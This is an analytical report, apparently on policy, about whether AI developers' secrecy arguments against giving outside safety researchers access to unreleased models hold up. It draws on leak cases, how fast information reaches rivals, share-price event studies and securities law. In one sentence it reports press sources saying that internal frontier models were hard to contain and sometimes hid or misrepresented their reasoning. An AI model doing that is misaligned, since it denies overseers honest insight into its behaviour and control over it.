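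| Capability result | Move people and computing power towards the same goal | Days to reassign them, months to get a result | Rivals can test the capability or have matched it |
| Pace of research | Spend more on computing power or on automating research | Months | Newer figures replace it |
| Training method | Use it in the next training run | Weeks to months | Rivals find an equally good method |

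No documented case supports the estimates of how long information about the pace of research or training methods stays useful to a rival. For other kinds of information, the cases give a rough guide. A release date is useful only briefly, while a surprising capability result can stay useful for months if the model remains unreleased.

### When a lead of weeks matters more

A stronger argument for developers than any of these cases is that a short lead may be worth more than it used to be if AI speeds up AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, and at that pace a four-week lead contains as much progress as seven or eight weeks did before. The leader can also use its best model to help build the next one, which could widen the gap. AI Frontiers asks why a company would give competitors tools that could speed up its own research.

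News of what a model can do might be enough to provoke a response from a rival, even without access to the model itself. Suppose a rival learns that a developer's internal model can do most of a researcher's work. The rival could move computing power from serving its customers to automating its own research, and it wouldn't need to know any secret training method to decide to do so. OpenAI's code red shows how quickly a company can change priorities. Within about two weeks of Gemini 3's release, Altman had delayed several projects to put more staff and computing power into ChatGPT. The Decoder's *Altman memo* also describes an accelerated model launch as part of that effort.

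This is a good reason to protect some capability results, but faster research also makes those results outdated sooner. If models improve twice as fast, a result that would have impressed rivals for six months may impress them for only three. Investors told Reuters that they expect the lead to pass repeatedly between the major developers as each releases new models. The large developers are also already automating their research, so a rival may have already made the decision that a leak would be expected to prompt.

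A rival can also rarely work out from a score how to reach it. At the launch of GPT-5.2, OpenAI announced that the model had matched or beaten human experts on 70.9% of the tasks in one test of professional work. Kahn reports that Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, declined to say exactly which training methods had produced the improvement.

A simple calculation shows when the score alone would matter. Let *a* be the probability, in a rival's judgement, that a capability is within reach of current methods. Let *b* be the probability that the rival would find the way in time if it is. Success is worth *V* and the attempt costs *C*, so the rival should try when

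a × b × V > C.

A rival will try to build a capability if the expected return, *a* × *b* × *V*, exceeds the cost of trying, *C*. Here *a* is the probability the rival gives to the capability being achievable, *b* is its chance of succeeding if so, and *V* is the value of success. News that someone has succeeded raises *a* to 1 but leaves *b* roughly where it was. With invented values of 50 for *V*, 10 for *C* and 0.3 for *b*, a rival that had put *a* at 0.4 expected a return of 6 and would not have tried. After the news it expects 15, so it starts. A rival that had put *a* at 0.9 already expected 13.5 and was already trying. If *b* is only 0.1, the expected return after the news is 5, and the rival still stays out. A leaked training method is more dangerous than the news because it raises *b*.

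A capability result is therefore most sensitive when it would surprise rivals who are close enough to act on it. Google's gains in pretraining nearly fit this description, since many specialists had doubted that such gains were still possible. A slightly better score on a familiar programming test would not surprise rivals, because every frontier developer already expects its competitors' next models to improve.

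## Finding out how soon rivals learn it anyway

If rivals already know a fact about an unreleased model, a researcher who leaks it does the developer no further harm, and if they would have found out a week later, the developer loses a week's head start. Baseline leakage is the chance that rivals learn a fact through existing channels, whether or not outside researchers have access. Estimates of how fast such facts spread range from days to years, largely because people measure different things.

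### Knowing, understanding and matching

Suppose that in March a developer finishes a model that can find software flaws no earlier model could. A rival hears about it in April. By September the rival's researchers have worked out roughly how the developer trained it, and the following January they have a model that can do the same. Counting from March, the awareness delay is one month, the method delay is six and the matching delay is ten.

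Only the awareness delay shows how well the developer kept the capability secret. The method delay shows how well it protected its know-how. The matching delay depends heavily on the rival's staff, money and computing power. It could have been most of a year even if the developer had announced the capability in March.

The matching delay is the easiest to measure, because anyone can compare the scores of released models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it for open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

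Other tests give different gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own capabilities index. Barry found a longer lag for cybersecurity alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* gives four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

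These figures measure time from a closed model's public release, when every rival can try it, so they don't show how long a capability stayed secret. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Some of the work of catching up also can't begin before release. Buck and Anders point out in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that open-weight developers probably trained their models largely on the output of stronger ones, which requires a model they can query. The three-month gap therefore doesn't show how long a leak would hurt a developer, or prove that rivals find everything out within three months.

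### The Mythos leak

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally made public an unusually full description of an unreleased model. It stored published and unpublished website content in one system, where every uploaded file was public unless someone marked it private. Anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve unpublished files without a login. Nolan (2026) broke the story in Fortune on the evening of 26 March, in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*. Alexandre Pauwels, a Cambridge security researcher who examined the material at Fortune's request, found close to 3,000 files that had never appeared on Anthropic's news or research pages.

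Many of the files were leftovers such as banners and logos, and the title of one image mentioned an employee's parental leave. But the files also included a draft announcement of a new model, with headings and a publication date. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) describes the draft at length. Anthropic called the model Claude Mythos and also used the name Capybara, for a new tier above its Opus models. According to the draft, training was complete, and the model got "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic considered it far ahead of every other model in cyber capabilities and planned to offer it first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their defences. The Decoder found in the drafts that the model was "very expensive for us to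 serve" and that Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release.

A rival who read this knew that the model existed, what it was good at, who would get it first and why a general release would not come soon. The passages Fortune quoted contained no numerical scores, price or training method.

Anthropic closed off the files after Fortune alerted it on 26 March. It blamed human error and described the material as early drafts that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. It also confirmed testing a model with early-access customers and called it "the most capable we've built to date". The confirmation, which investors could also read, was useful even to rivals who had seen the drafts, because an unpublished draft may be out of date or exaggerated.

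Anthropic first put the model into general internal use on 24 February, 30 days before the Fortune story, and announced it on 7 April, 12 days after the story. Anyone who learned of Mythos from Fortune therefore had a 12-day head start. Fortune did not report how long the files had been open, so a rival that found them itself could have had longer.

Twelve days was short compared with the time a rival would need to catch up. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic's Logan Graham estimated that other companies would release models with similar capabilities in six to 18 months. If rivals had started work only on hearing the news, the leak could have shortened that delay by 12 days at most. Axios had already reported that OpenAI and other large companies were working on such models, so some had probably started before the leak.

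On 31 March, five days after the first story, Anthropic exposed source code for Claude Code, its popular programming tool. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reports that the company uploaded around 500,000 lines to a site where developers share software. The code was for the tool's harness, the software that provides the model's instructions for using other programs and limits what it may do. Nolan judged this leak potentially more damaging to Anthropic than the draft announcement. Rivals could learn from the draft that a model existed, but with the code they could study how part of a product worked and use that know-how to improve their own products.

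Anthropic attributed the code exposure to human error as well, and the company had already exposed an early version of the same tool in February 2025. In Nolan's account, no outside safety researcher was involved in any of these incidents. Companies known for secrecy have similar accidents. In 2018, Apple left the names of new iPhones in a public file on its website hours before their launch. Nolan notes that AI coding tools now make such files easier to find, because they can search large sets of public files for patterns that a person would miss.

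### Other channels

Roy Paz of the security company LayerX found further evidence in the exposed Claude Code source code that Anthropic was preparing to launch Capybara, the unreleased model, and thought it would probably have a fast and a slow version. A week later Anthropic announced the model but gave access only to selected organisations. Software traces can show that a launch is near without showing how widely the model will be released, so a rival that rushed out a product to compete with a general release would have misjudged this one.

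Employees who talk to journalists are another source. On 24 November 2026 Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The sources said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, that the models were hard to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. The story includes no test scores, training methods or release dates. Either company would have learned little about the other from it, because each had stronger models in-house and could assume that its rival did too, and OpenAI had published a measurement of an unreleased model only days before.

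Other reports from insiders are narrower and more useful. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a question-and-answer session that the company would first release GPT-5.6 as a limited preview to a small group of partners, according to two people who spoke to The Information. Rivals could then read a release plan that OpenAI had meant for employees. In September, three days before Claude Opus 5.5 came out, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a new release.

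Developers sometimes test an unreleased model on a public leaderboard under an invented name. In May 2024, a model called im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot appeared on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers from two unidentified models. OpenAI released GPT-4o about a week later, and William Fedus, an OpenAI researcher, confirmed that the model had been a version of GPT-4o. Users could learn more about its quality by judging its answers than they would have from a press report, but they had to guess who had made it.

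Staff who change employers can bring a rival far more information than a leaderboard reveals, but outsiders can only tell when they moved. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes a run of departures from xAI and other companies in February 2026. These departures are not evidence that anyone took secrets to a rival. One Anthropic researcher, for example, was leaving partly to write poetry. People also share information without changing jobs. Buck, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, often hears "great gossip" about one AI company from friends at another, and says that some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors.

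Studies of the American steel industry suggest how common such talk can be. *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms* (Schrader, 1990) surveyed 294 technically minded middle managers. In the previous year, 85% had received a request for specific technical information from a colleague at another firm, and 83% had provided some. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) interviewed managers at eleven steel producers and found that ten traded know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Engineers refused requests for information they considered vital to their own firm's position and helped with the rest, expecting a favour in return. If AI researchers behave similarly, rivals will hear a good deal about what a model is like but much less about how to build it.

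Developers also brief outsiders deliberately. Anthropic's early-access customers were using Mythos before the leak. The exposed files described a retreat in the English countryside where chief executives of European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities, and Anthropic told Fortune it had been hosting such events for a year. Governments often see models early too, as the British AI Security Institute did with Claude Opus 4.5. Investor briefings are harder to date, since neither side has much reason to publicise them. Each briefing adds people who could accidentally reveal something to a rival, though the briefing itself is not a leak. An outside researcher would be joining a group that already includes customers and officials.

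Sometimes the developer itself announces an unreleased capability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI was pausing some of its work on Astra but would eventually release it. Eight days later, OpenAI disclosed that the model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September it was still promising a broad release soon, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Rivals therefore had at least 22 days' notice of the model and at least 14 days' notice of its cybersecurity capabilities. In mid-August, Anthropic made a similar disclosure about an internal model it called "Model 2", which appeared to be stronger than Mythos and which it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees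 AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

| Channel | Case | What came out | Days before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental exposure | Mythos draft, 26 March 2026 | Existence, main strengths, cost, release plan | 12 |
| Trace in software | Capybara in Claude Code, 31 March 2026 | Signs of a coming launch | 7 |
| Press report from insiders | Anthropic's plans, 19 September 2026 | A release was under consideration | 3 |
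| Anonymous public test | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Quality of its answers, but not its maker | About 7 |
| Government testing | Claude Opus 4.5, 13 November 2025 | The model itself, to the testers only | 11 |
| Developer's own statement | Astra, 10 August 2026 | Existence and a plan to release it | At least 22 |

The Mythos figure is the number of days to the 7 April announcement, since there was no general release that day. These cases are examples, not averages. In most of them, the news came out within about two weeks before the release, leaving a rival little time to do anything except change the date or price of a product it already has.

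### How far ahead insiders are

Buck and Anders try to measure the gap between what insiders and outsiders know. They ask whether Buck could do more to make AI go well with the private information that comes with a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, or with a crystal ball that shows what Buck would otherwise learn *n* months from now, including rumours. Buck guesses that the two are equally useful when *n* is about 2.5. The median answer from AI company staff whom Buck asked was similar.

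The estimate combines several kinds of knowledge, and insiders are further ahead in some than in others. Buck thinks their most important advantage is knowing about safety work and their employer's attitudes. They know how the company trains a model's character and how it combines safety training with capability training. They also see how colleagues react to evidence that a model is misbehaving, which is hardly a trade secret but is difficult to judge from outside.

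Advance knowledge of capabilities used to be worth more because companies kept them secret for longer. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and it kept the advances behind its reasoning model o1 secret for about ten months. Buck and Anders argue that competition now pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them, so employees don't learn about capabilities much earlier than everyone else. Even Mythos, which Anthropic held back from general release, fits this argument, because the company published the model's test results within weeks of first using it internally.

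Buck ranks algorithms and model design last. Outsiders can study how open-weight models work, and these models are not far behind closed ones, which suggests that the leading companies have few large technical secrets. One exception was the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew these laws before DeepMind published them.

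This ranking is about safety, so the low rank of algorithms does not show that know-how is commercially unimportant. A method that cuts training costs by a fifth may teach a safety researcher nothing but be very valuable to a competitor. The ranking is more informative about capabilities, because Buck's question about how early people inside the company know what a model can do is close to the one a rival would ask.

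The comparison with an outsider is also imperfect because Buck, the outsider, is well connected. Friends at AI companies tell Buck what their employers would allow them to share, and other researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be important secrets. A rival with hundreds of researchers may hear more, or people may be more careful around its staff. Buck and Anders observe that employees have no special view of other companies and must wait for that news. They expect the gap to widen if one company pulls ahead, since it would face less pressure to release its models and people might gossip less. That may already be happening. By early December 2026, Anthropic had kept one model internal for more than three months, although it had chosen to publish a measure of that model's progress.

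### What a survey of older industries adds

Edwin Mansfield made the first systematic attempt to measure how quickly industrial information reaches rivals in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). He used data from 100 American firms and found that rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, on average. Details of how it worked generally leaked out within about a year.

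A decision to develop a product resembles an AI company's decision to train a certain kind of model or pursue a line of research. Details of how a product works are closer to know-how. Mansfield found that both leaked, which suggests that firms struggle to keep either kind of secret for long, even with good commercial reasons to try. The same is probably true in AI, where people who know the secrets also talk to colleagues elsewhere and change jobs.

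The speed does not carry over so easily. Suppose a secret has the same chance of leaking every day and takes *M* months to leak on average. The probability that it leaks within *T* months is

P = 1 − e^(−T/M).

The middle of Mansfield's range puts *M* at 15 months. Mythos went from general internal use to its announcement in six weeks, or about 1.4 months, so the probability of a leak in that time is 9%. Over the ten months that OpenAI had to keep o1 secret, it would be 49%. At the rate secrets leak in ordinary industry, then, most AI models would be released before their secrets got out.

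AI companies probably leak faster than that. Several of the largest are clustered around San Francisco, and journalists follow them more closely than they followed makers of industrial machinery. If the average were two months instead of 15, the probability of a leak would be 50% over six weeks and more than 99% over ten months. The two-month figure is invented, and a constant daily chance is a simplification, because more people learn about a model as its launch approaches. Still, a claim that rivals would find out anyway has to specify a period, because it is much more plausible for a model that stays internal for a year than for one that ships next month.

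Other industry research measures different delays and can't replace Mansfield's survey. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators took about 70% as long as the original firm and spent about 65% as much. For roughly one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the first firm had a technical lead that its patents did not reveal. The study measured how long rivals took to match a product, and this was long even when they could buy the product and take it apart.

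*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* traces ideas through citations and finds that the most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation shows that somebody used an idea, perhaps years after first hearing of it, so a developer that relied on the 4.8-year figure would greatly overestimate how long its rivals stay ignorant.

### Secrets that held and leaks nobody saw

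A developer can rightly object that the public cases are a biased sample, because leaks like the Mythos draft get reported and secrecy that lasts until launch usually doesn't. Some secrets have held. One steel producer in von Hippel's study was the only small mill able to roll a particular shape. It kept the technique secret for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at a trade meeting. Buck has heard that OpenAI, while keeping quiet about the training that led to o1, wrongly assumed that other companies already knew about it.

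Public cases also miss leaks that reach a rival but not the press. OpenAI heard about Anthropic's chatbot in late 2022, but the public learned of this only about a year later, when Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported it in The Atlantic. Until then, a count of public leaks would have treated that secret as kept. In some of the industries von Hippel studied, engineers traded know-how covertly, not necessarily with their managers' approval. Public cases therefore make leaks look more common than they are if one ignores the secrets that held, and less common if one ignores private conversations, and nobody outside the companies knows which error is larger.

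A developer could make a better estimate from its own records. It could list every model it has trained, including those it never released, and note when each first appeared in a news story, a piece of software or a competitor's public remarks. If the existence of five of its last 20 models had become public before any announcement, it could estimate the baseline leak rate at 25%. The true rate might be higher, because the count would leave out whatever rivals had learned in private.

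The developer's other objection is that leaks are usually partial, and the cases support this. The name Q\*, an early label for the work that became o1, appeared in the press in November 2023. Outsiders spent months guessing what it meant, and OpenAI did not release o1 until September 2024. The Mythos draft described the model's strengths without numbers, and the sources for Mills's story did not describe any model in enough detail for a rival to copy it. Baseline leakage is therefore high for the existence of a stronger model, lower for exact results and probably lowest for training methods. A researcher who tests a model for three weeks will also learn of weaknesses that no draft blog post mentions.

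Sharing information does a firm little harm if the recipient could soon get something similar elsewhere, as Schrader argues about steel producers. After 26 March 2026, Anthropic had little reason to keep a researcher away from Mythos merely to hide that the model existed or that it was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. Anthropic could still want to protect the exact scores and the flaws, which it did not publish until April.

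## Checking whether the information moves share prices

Shares in cybersecurity companies fell sharply on 27 March 2026, the first trading day after Fortune's Mythos story, but the whole market fell that day too. The drop therefore seems to give only limited support to developers who say that leaks about unreleased models can move share prices. Their argument is also usually about a developer's listed partners and investors, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia, not about companies that sell security software.

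### Separating the news from the market

An event study estimates what a share would have done without the news and subtracts this from what it did. The difference is the abnormal return:

AR = R − (a + b × M).

Here *R* is the share's actual return, *M* is the market's return on the same day, and *b* is how strongly the share usually moves with the market. *a* is the share's average daily drift, which is small enough to ignore for a single day. An analyst estimates *a* and *b* from earlier trading. *Aspect-Level Obfuscated Sentiment in Thai Financial Disclosures* (2025) applied the method to 189 Thai companies, using 250 days of earlier trading. It also tried two other ways of predicting each share's return, one from the share's own past average and one from five factors such as company size and profitability.

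The analyst also has to match the news to the right day. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) uses the common rule that news arriving after the market closes counts towards the next trading day. Fortune published on a Thursday evening, so the day to examine is Friday 27 March.

### The day after the Mythos story

The Global X Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that holds shares in many security companies, closed down 4.5%, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in VPN Central's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report* (2026). CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler each fell more than 5%. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.7%, as the Associated Press (2026) reported. If the fund usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, its predicted return was about −2.0%, so

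AR = −4.5% − (−2.0%) = −2.5%.

The market therefore explains nearly half of the fall. The result depends heavily on the comparison. If the market had fallen only 1%, the abnormal return would have been −3.3%. The abnormal return was −2.0% when measured against the Nasdaq composite, which contains more technology companies and fell 2.1%. The calculation also assumes a sensitivity of 1.2.

A fund's price moves for other reasons every day, so an abnormal return means little until it is compared with the fund's usual ones. If the fund's daily abnormal returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a move of 2.5 points or more in either direction would happen about one trading day in ten, and would be weak evidence that the story mattered. If the standard deviation were 1 point, a move that large would happen about one day in 80, and would be fairly strong evidence.

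It is also easy to find a falling sector after the event. If an analyst checks 20 unrelated sectors on an ordinary day, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% test for an unusual move is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

This objection has less force here, because anyone who read that Mythos was exceptionally good at finding security flaws would have looked at cybersecurity first. The relative losses within the sector are also consistent with the leak causing some of the selling. By mid-morning in New York, CrowdStrike was down 5.4%, while Tenable, which helps customers find and manage flaws in their software, was down 8.3%, according to Sharecast News' *US cybersecurity stocks slide on leaked details of new Anthropic AI model* (2026). The story probably caused part of the fall, but one day of trading is not enough to tell how much. The sector was already weak, and XTB's *Anthropic leak and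 a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026) attributed the selling partly to a different Anthropic product, a code-scanning tool announced in February.

Several professionals thought investors had misread the news. The bank Berenberg called the sell-off "harsh", arguing that helping developers write safer code competes with only about 1.2% of the cybersecurity market. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that analysts at Stephens, an investment bank, said the draft warned about attackers misusing the model, which could make customers buy more protection. Palo Alto's chief executive bought about $10 million of the company's shares during the sell-off.

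Prices did not recover at once. On 9 April, two days after Anthropic officially announced Mythos, Zscaler closed down 11.4%, CrowdStrike 7.5% and Palo Alto 3.9%, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*. Zscaler had also received mixed analyst reviews. By late May, however, CrowdStrike had reportedly risen about 45% in a month and Palo Alto about 40%. The rising market explains only part of these gains. The S&P 500 rose about 15% in three months, from 6,369 on 27 March to 7,354 on 26 June (the closing level in KRMG's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 6/26/2026*, 2026). If CrowdStrike moved 1.2% for every 1% move in the index, that three-month gain would account for less than half of its one-month rise.

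The recovery suggests that the fall was an overreaction, but the leaked information could still have been valuable to a trader. Someone who sold CrowdStrike shares on 26 March and bought them back at the next day's close would have avoided a loss of more than 5%.

### Product launches in February 2026

The announcement of the code-scanning tool is better evidence about cause because its timing is known to the minute. Anthropic announced Claude Code Security at 1 p.m. New York time on 20 February, and security shares began to fall within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). By 24 February, CrowdStrike had lost nearly 17%, Okta 13%, Zscaler 11% and Palo Alto 8.6%. These figures are not adjusted for movements in the wider market. A weekly figure would be even less reliable because Palo Alto had published poor quarterly results a few days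 before the announcement, according to Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare*.

A similar fall had occurred three weeks earlier, after Anthropic released plugins on Friday 30 January that adapted Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, to fields such as law, finance and sales. Anthropic had billed the plugins as a relatively small update (Fortune, 2026), but software shares slumped the following Tuesday on fears that such tools could replace existing products (CNN, 2026). Shares in financial-services companies also fell that week when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and described it as good at financial research.

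A developer may therefore misjudge which of its secrets will move share prices. It might share the plugins freely with a tester and keep back a model that investors would ignore. Price reactions can also reverse quickly. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and financial information, fell 16% on 3 February and rose 11.8% on 24 February, when Anthropic presented itself as a partner to such companies, according to the financial website Fintool.

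### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

The largest fall in share prices followed a public release that investors at first ignored. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, and specialists noticed it immediately. American markets traded for four days before the main fall on Monday 27 January, when Nvidia lost 17.0%, or roughly $590 billion in market value. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) found that public attention also peaked a week after the release.

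*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares this episode with the July 2026 release of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The percentages below are raw price changes. The first column covers 27 January, and the second covers 16 and 17 July.

| Company or index | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
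| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Zhipu AI | No figure | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |

R1 and Kimi K3 were both close to the best models of their day, but different companies' shares fell most in each case. R1 seemed to show that a strong model could be very cheap to train. DeepSeek put the cost of training its base model at about $5.6 million, while an outside estimate for GPT-4 was $79 million. If that was right, AI companies might need far fewer of Nvidia's chips. Kimi K3 was not especially cheap, so it changed expectations about chips much less. It was bad news mainly for Zhipu and MiniMax, Chinese developers that sold similar models and had few other businesses.

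Taboga does not claim that the releases caused all of these movements. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July investors were also revaluing chipmakers while the conflict between the United States and Iran worsened. Investors seem to have been wrong about R1, since Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

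The R1 release also shows that share prices can react days after publication. Someone who understood the model on 21 January could have sold Nvidia shares before the fall using only public information. Prices may likewise not react to a leak about an unreleased model on the day it happens, so an event study covering only that day could miss the effect.

### Averages over many releases

Well-known share price falls are a poor sample because journalists write about the releases that coincide with them. Studies that start from a list of releases avoid this problem, and averaging across the releases reduces noise. If unrelated events typically move a share by 3% during the period studied, the average over 29 independent releases has a typical error of 3%/√29, or about 0.6%.

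Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 by other developers. They measured how closely each company's shares had moved with the growth of AI use on OpenRouter, a service offering access to hundreds of models. They then compared the fifth of companies most positively exposed to this growth with the least positively exposed fifth.

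The most exposed group outperformed the others by 1.7% from the release day to five trading days later. Adjusting for the market and other common factors reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was significant only at the 10% level. Some gap would have appeared without a release, because the exposed companies also gained about 0.34% a week on the others in weeks with no major launch. Share prices responded less to the 36 lesser releases.

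The gap began to open five days before the release and eventually reached about 3.5%. Perhaps half of it came before the launch. Investors may have been acting on rumours, leaks or announced dates, which would mean that share prices already reflected part of the information. But the exposed companies may just have been doing well at the time, and the study provides no way to distinguish between these explanations.

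These results provide little information about the developers' partners. AppLovin, which helps mobile app makers advertise, had the highest exposure in the S&P 500. The average exposure for high-technology companies was close to zero, and the chipmaker AMD's was among the most negative.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) examined 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around releases of closed models and rose by about as much around releases of open-weight models. Across all releases, the effect was close to zero. The results for shares were too noisy to support a firm conclusion. A major release can therefore easily have no visible effect on prices, and a developer that expects an effect needs a specific reason.

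### Why partners' shares move less

Amazon has invested in Anthropic and OpenAI, Alphabet in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. These stakes are worth a great deal, but they are small beside the rest of each company. If a stake makes up a fraction *s* of an investor's own market value, and news raises the developer's value by *g*, the investor's shares should rise by about

s × g.

Suppose a company worth $3 trillion holds a $150 billion stake in the developer, so *s* is 0.05. News that adds 10% to the developer's value should lift the investor's shares by 0.5%, or $15 billion. But a large company's shares often move by more than 0.5% in a day for no obvious reason, so an event study would be unlikely to detect the effect.

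The direction of the price move can be uncertain too. A better Claude model raises the value of Alphabet's stake in Anthropic but competes with Alphabet's Gemini models. Amazon may gain twice, from its stake in Anthropic and from the work a popular model brings to its data centres. Taboga similarly argues that the large companies' cloud services and other products can offset losses. In January 2025 Amazon's shares rose slightly while the market fell, and in July 2026 Microsoft's fell less than the market.

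Nvidia is the only company among those usually named that depends for most of its business on how much computing power AI developers buy. CrowdStrike and Thomson Reuters are exposed because investors fear AI could replace what these companies sell. Some security companies also work with Anthropic on defence, but their shares fell because of the threat to their products, not the partnership.

### What changed when Anthropic was listed

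Before 19 November 2026, nobody could buy Anthropic shares on a stock exchange, but traders could bet on the company's value through futures on cryptocurrency exchanges. These futures fell 1.8% around the release of Kimi K3. Taboga warns that such futures can be thinly traded and are not comparable with ordinary shares.

Since the listing, investors can buy shares in Anthropic itself, whose whole value depends on its models, so *s* in the formula above is now 1. News that adds 10% to Anthropic's value should raise its share price by 10%, while it might raise a large investor's by only 0.5%. A serious flaw that delays an important model could lower Anthropic's share price just as directly. Zhipu's 35.1% fall shows how far a specialised developer's shares can move when its competitive position changes, although Anthropic is much larger and has a stronger hold on its customers.

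The argument from share prices has therefore become much stronger for Anthropic, though more for its own shares than for its partners'. It is weaker for a developer that is still private. Nobody can yet measure the effect properly, because by 4 December Anthropic's shares had traded for only eleven days, far short of the 250 the Thai study used, and new shares are often volatile. On the second day of trading, XTB reported that Anthropic's shares had lost gains made since the listing.

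### Which facts could move a price

Information about an unreleased model could most plausibly move share prices if it revealed a surprising ability to do work that listed companies sell. Cybersecurity shares fell after both the code-scanning tool and the Mythos draft, and an evaluator who tests an unreleased model's hacking skills would learn this kind of fact. The developer can't remove the risk by hiding the launch date or the training method, because the evaluator is there to establish the sensitive fact itself.

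Evidence that a strong model costs far less to train or run than investors believe could also move share prices, particularly Nvidia's. A researcher who only sends prompts to the model would not normally see its training costs, though an embedded evaluator might.

The mere fact that a stronger model exists is much less likely to move share prices, since investors already expect every large developer to have one. The same is true of a slightly higher test score or a launch date a few days away, unless the developer is publicly traded and the news changes what investors expect it to earn. There is no comparable evidence about the pace of a developer's research. Information about that pace could plausibly affect the developer's own shares, but an effect on a partner worth trillions of dollars would be hard to detect.

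A developer that gives share prices as its reason for secrecy should be able to name the company whose shares would move and say whether they would rise or fall. With Mythos, the direction would have been hard to predict, since professional analysts who knew what was in the draft still disagreed about whether it was bad news for security companies.

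## Applying the rules on trading and on contact between competitors

A developer may cite securities or competition law as its reason for turning down an outside safety researcher. Securities rules limit what a listed company can tell selected people, but American rules expressly let it share price-sensitive information with someone who agrees to keep it confidential, and then forbid that person to trade on it. Competition law limits what rivals can learn about each other, and matters mainly when one evaluator works for several developers.

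### When information is material

Insider-trading law concerns material nonpublic information, which is unpublished information that a reasonable investor would consider important to a trading decision. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988). Basic, a supplier to the steel industry, publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger. Its managers had been talking to Combustion Engineering since 1976, and in December 1978 Basic's board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued, arguing that the denials had kept the price down.

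The Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information. For an event that may never happen, judges weigh both its probability and how much it would matter to the company as a whole. A takeover is the most important thing that can happen to a small company, so talks about one can be material early on, even though most such talks fail. The Court rejected a rule that talks are immaterial until they reach a set stage, such as agreement on price.

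An unreleased model is uncertain in a similar way. Suppose it has a 40% chance of reaching the market, and its release would add 10% to the developer's value. The expected gain is

0.4 × 10% = 4%.

If a partner's stake in the developer makes up 5% of the partner's own value, the partner's expected gain is 0.05 × 4%, or 0.2%. The Court set no numerical threshold and did not tell judges to multiply, but the example shows how the same fact can be material to a developer and trivial to its partner.

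The Court also found that managers' reasons for wanting secrecy have no bearing on whether a fact is material. A developer therefore can't make a test score material by calling it commercially sensitive. A training method might be valuable to a rival but matter little to an ordinary shareholder. A later fall in the share price doesn't settle whether a fact was material either. *Securities misrepresentations or omissions materiality*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, directs jurors to judge materiality by the circumstances at the time.

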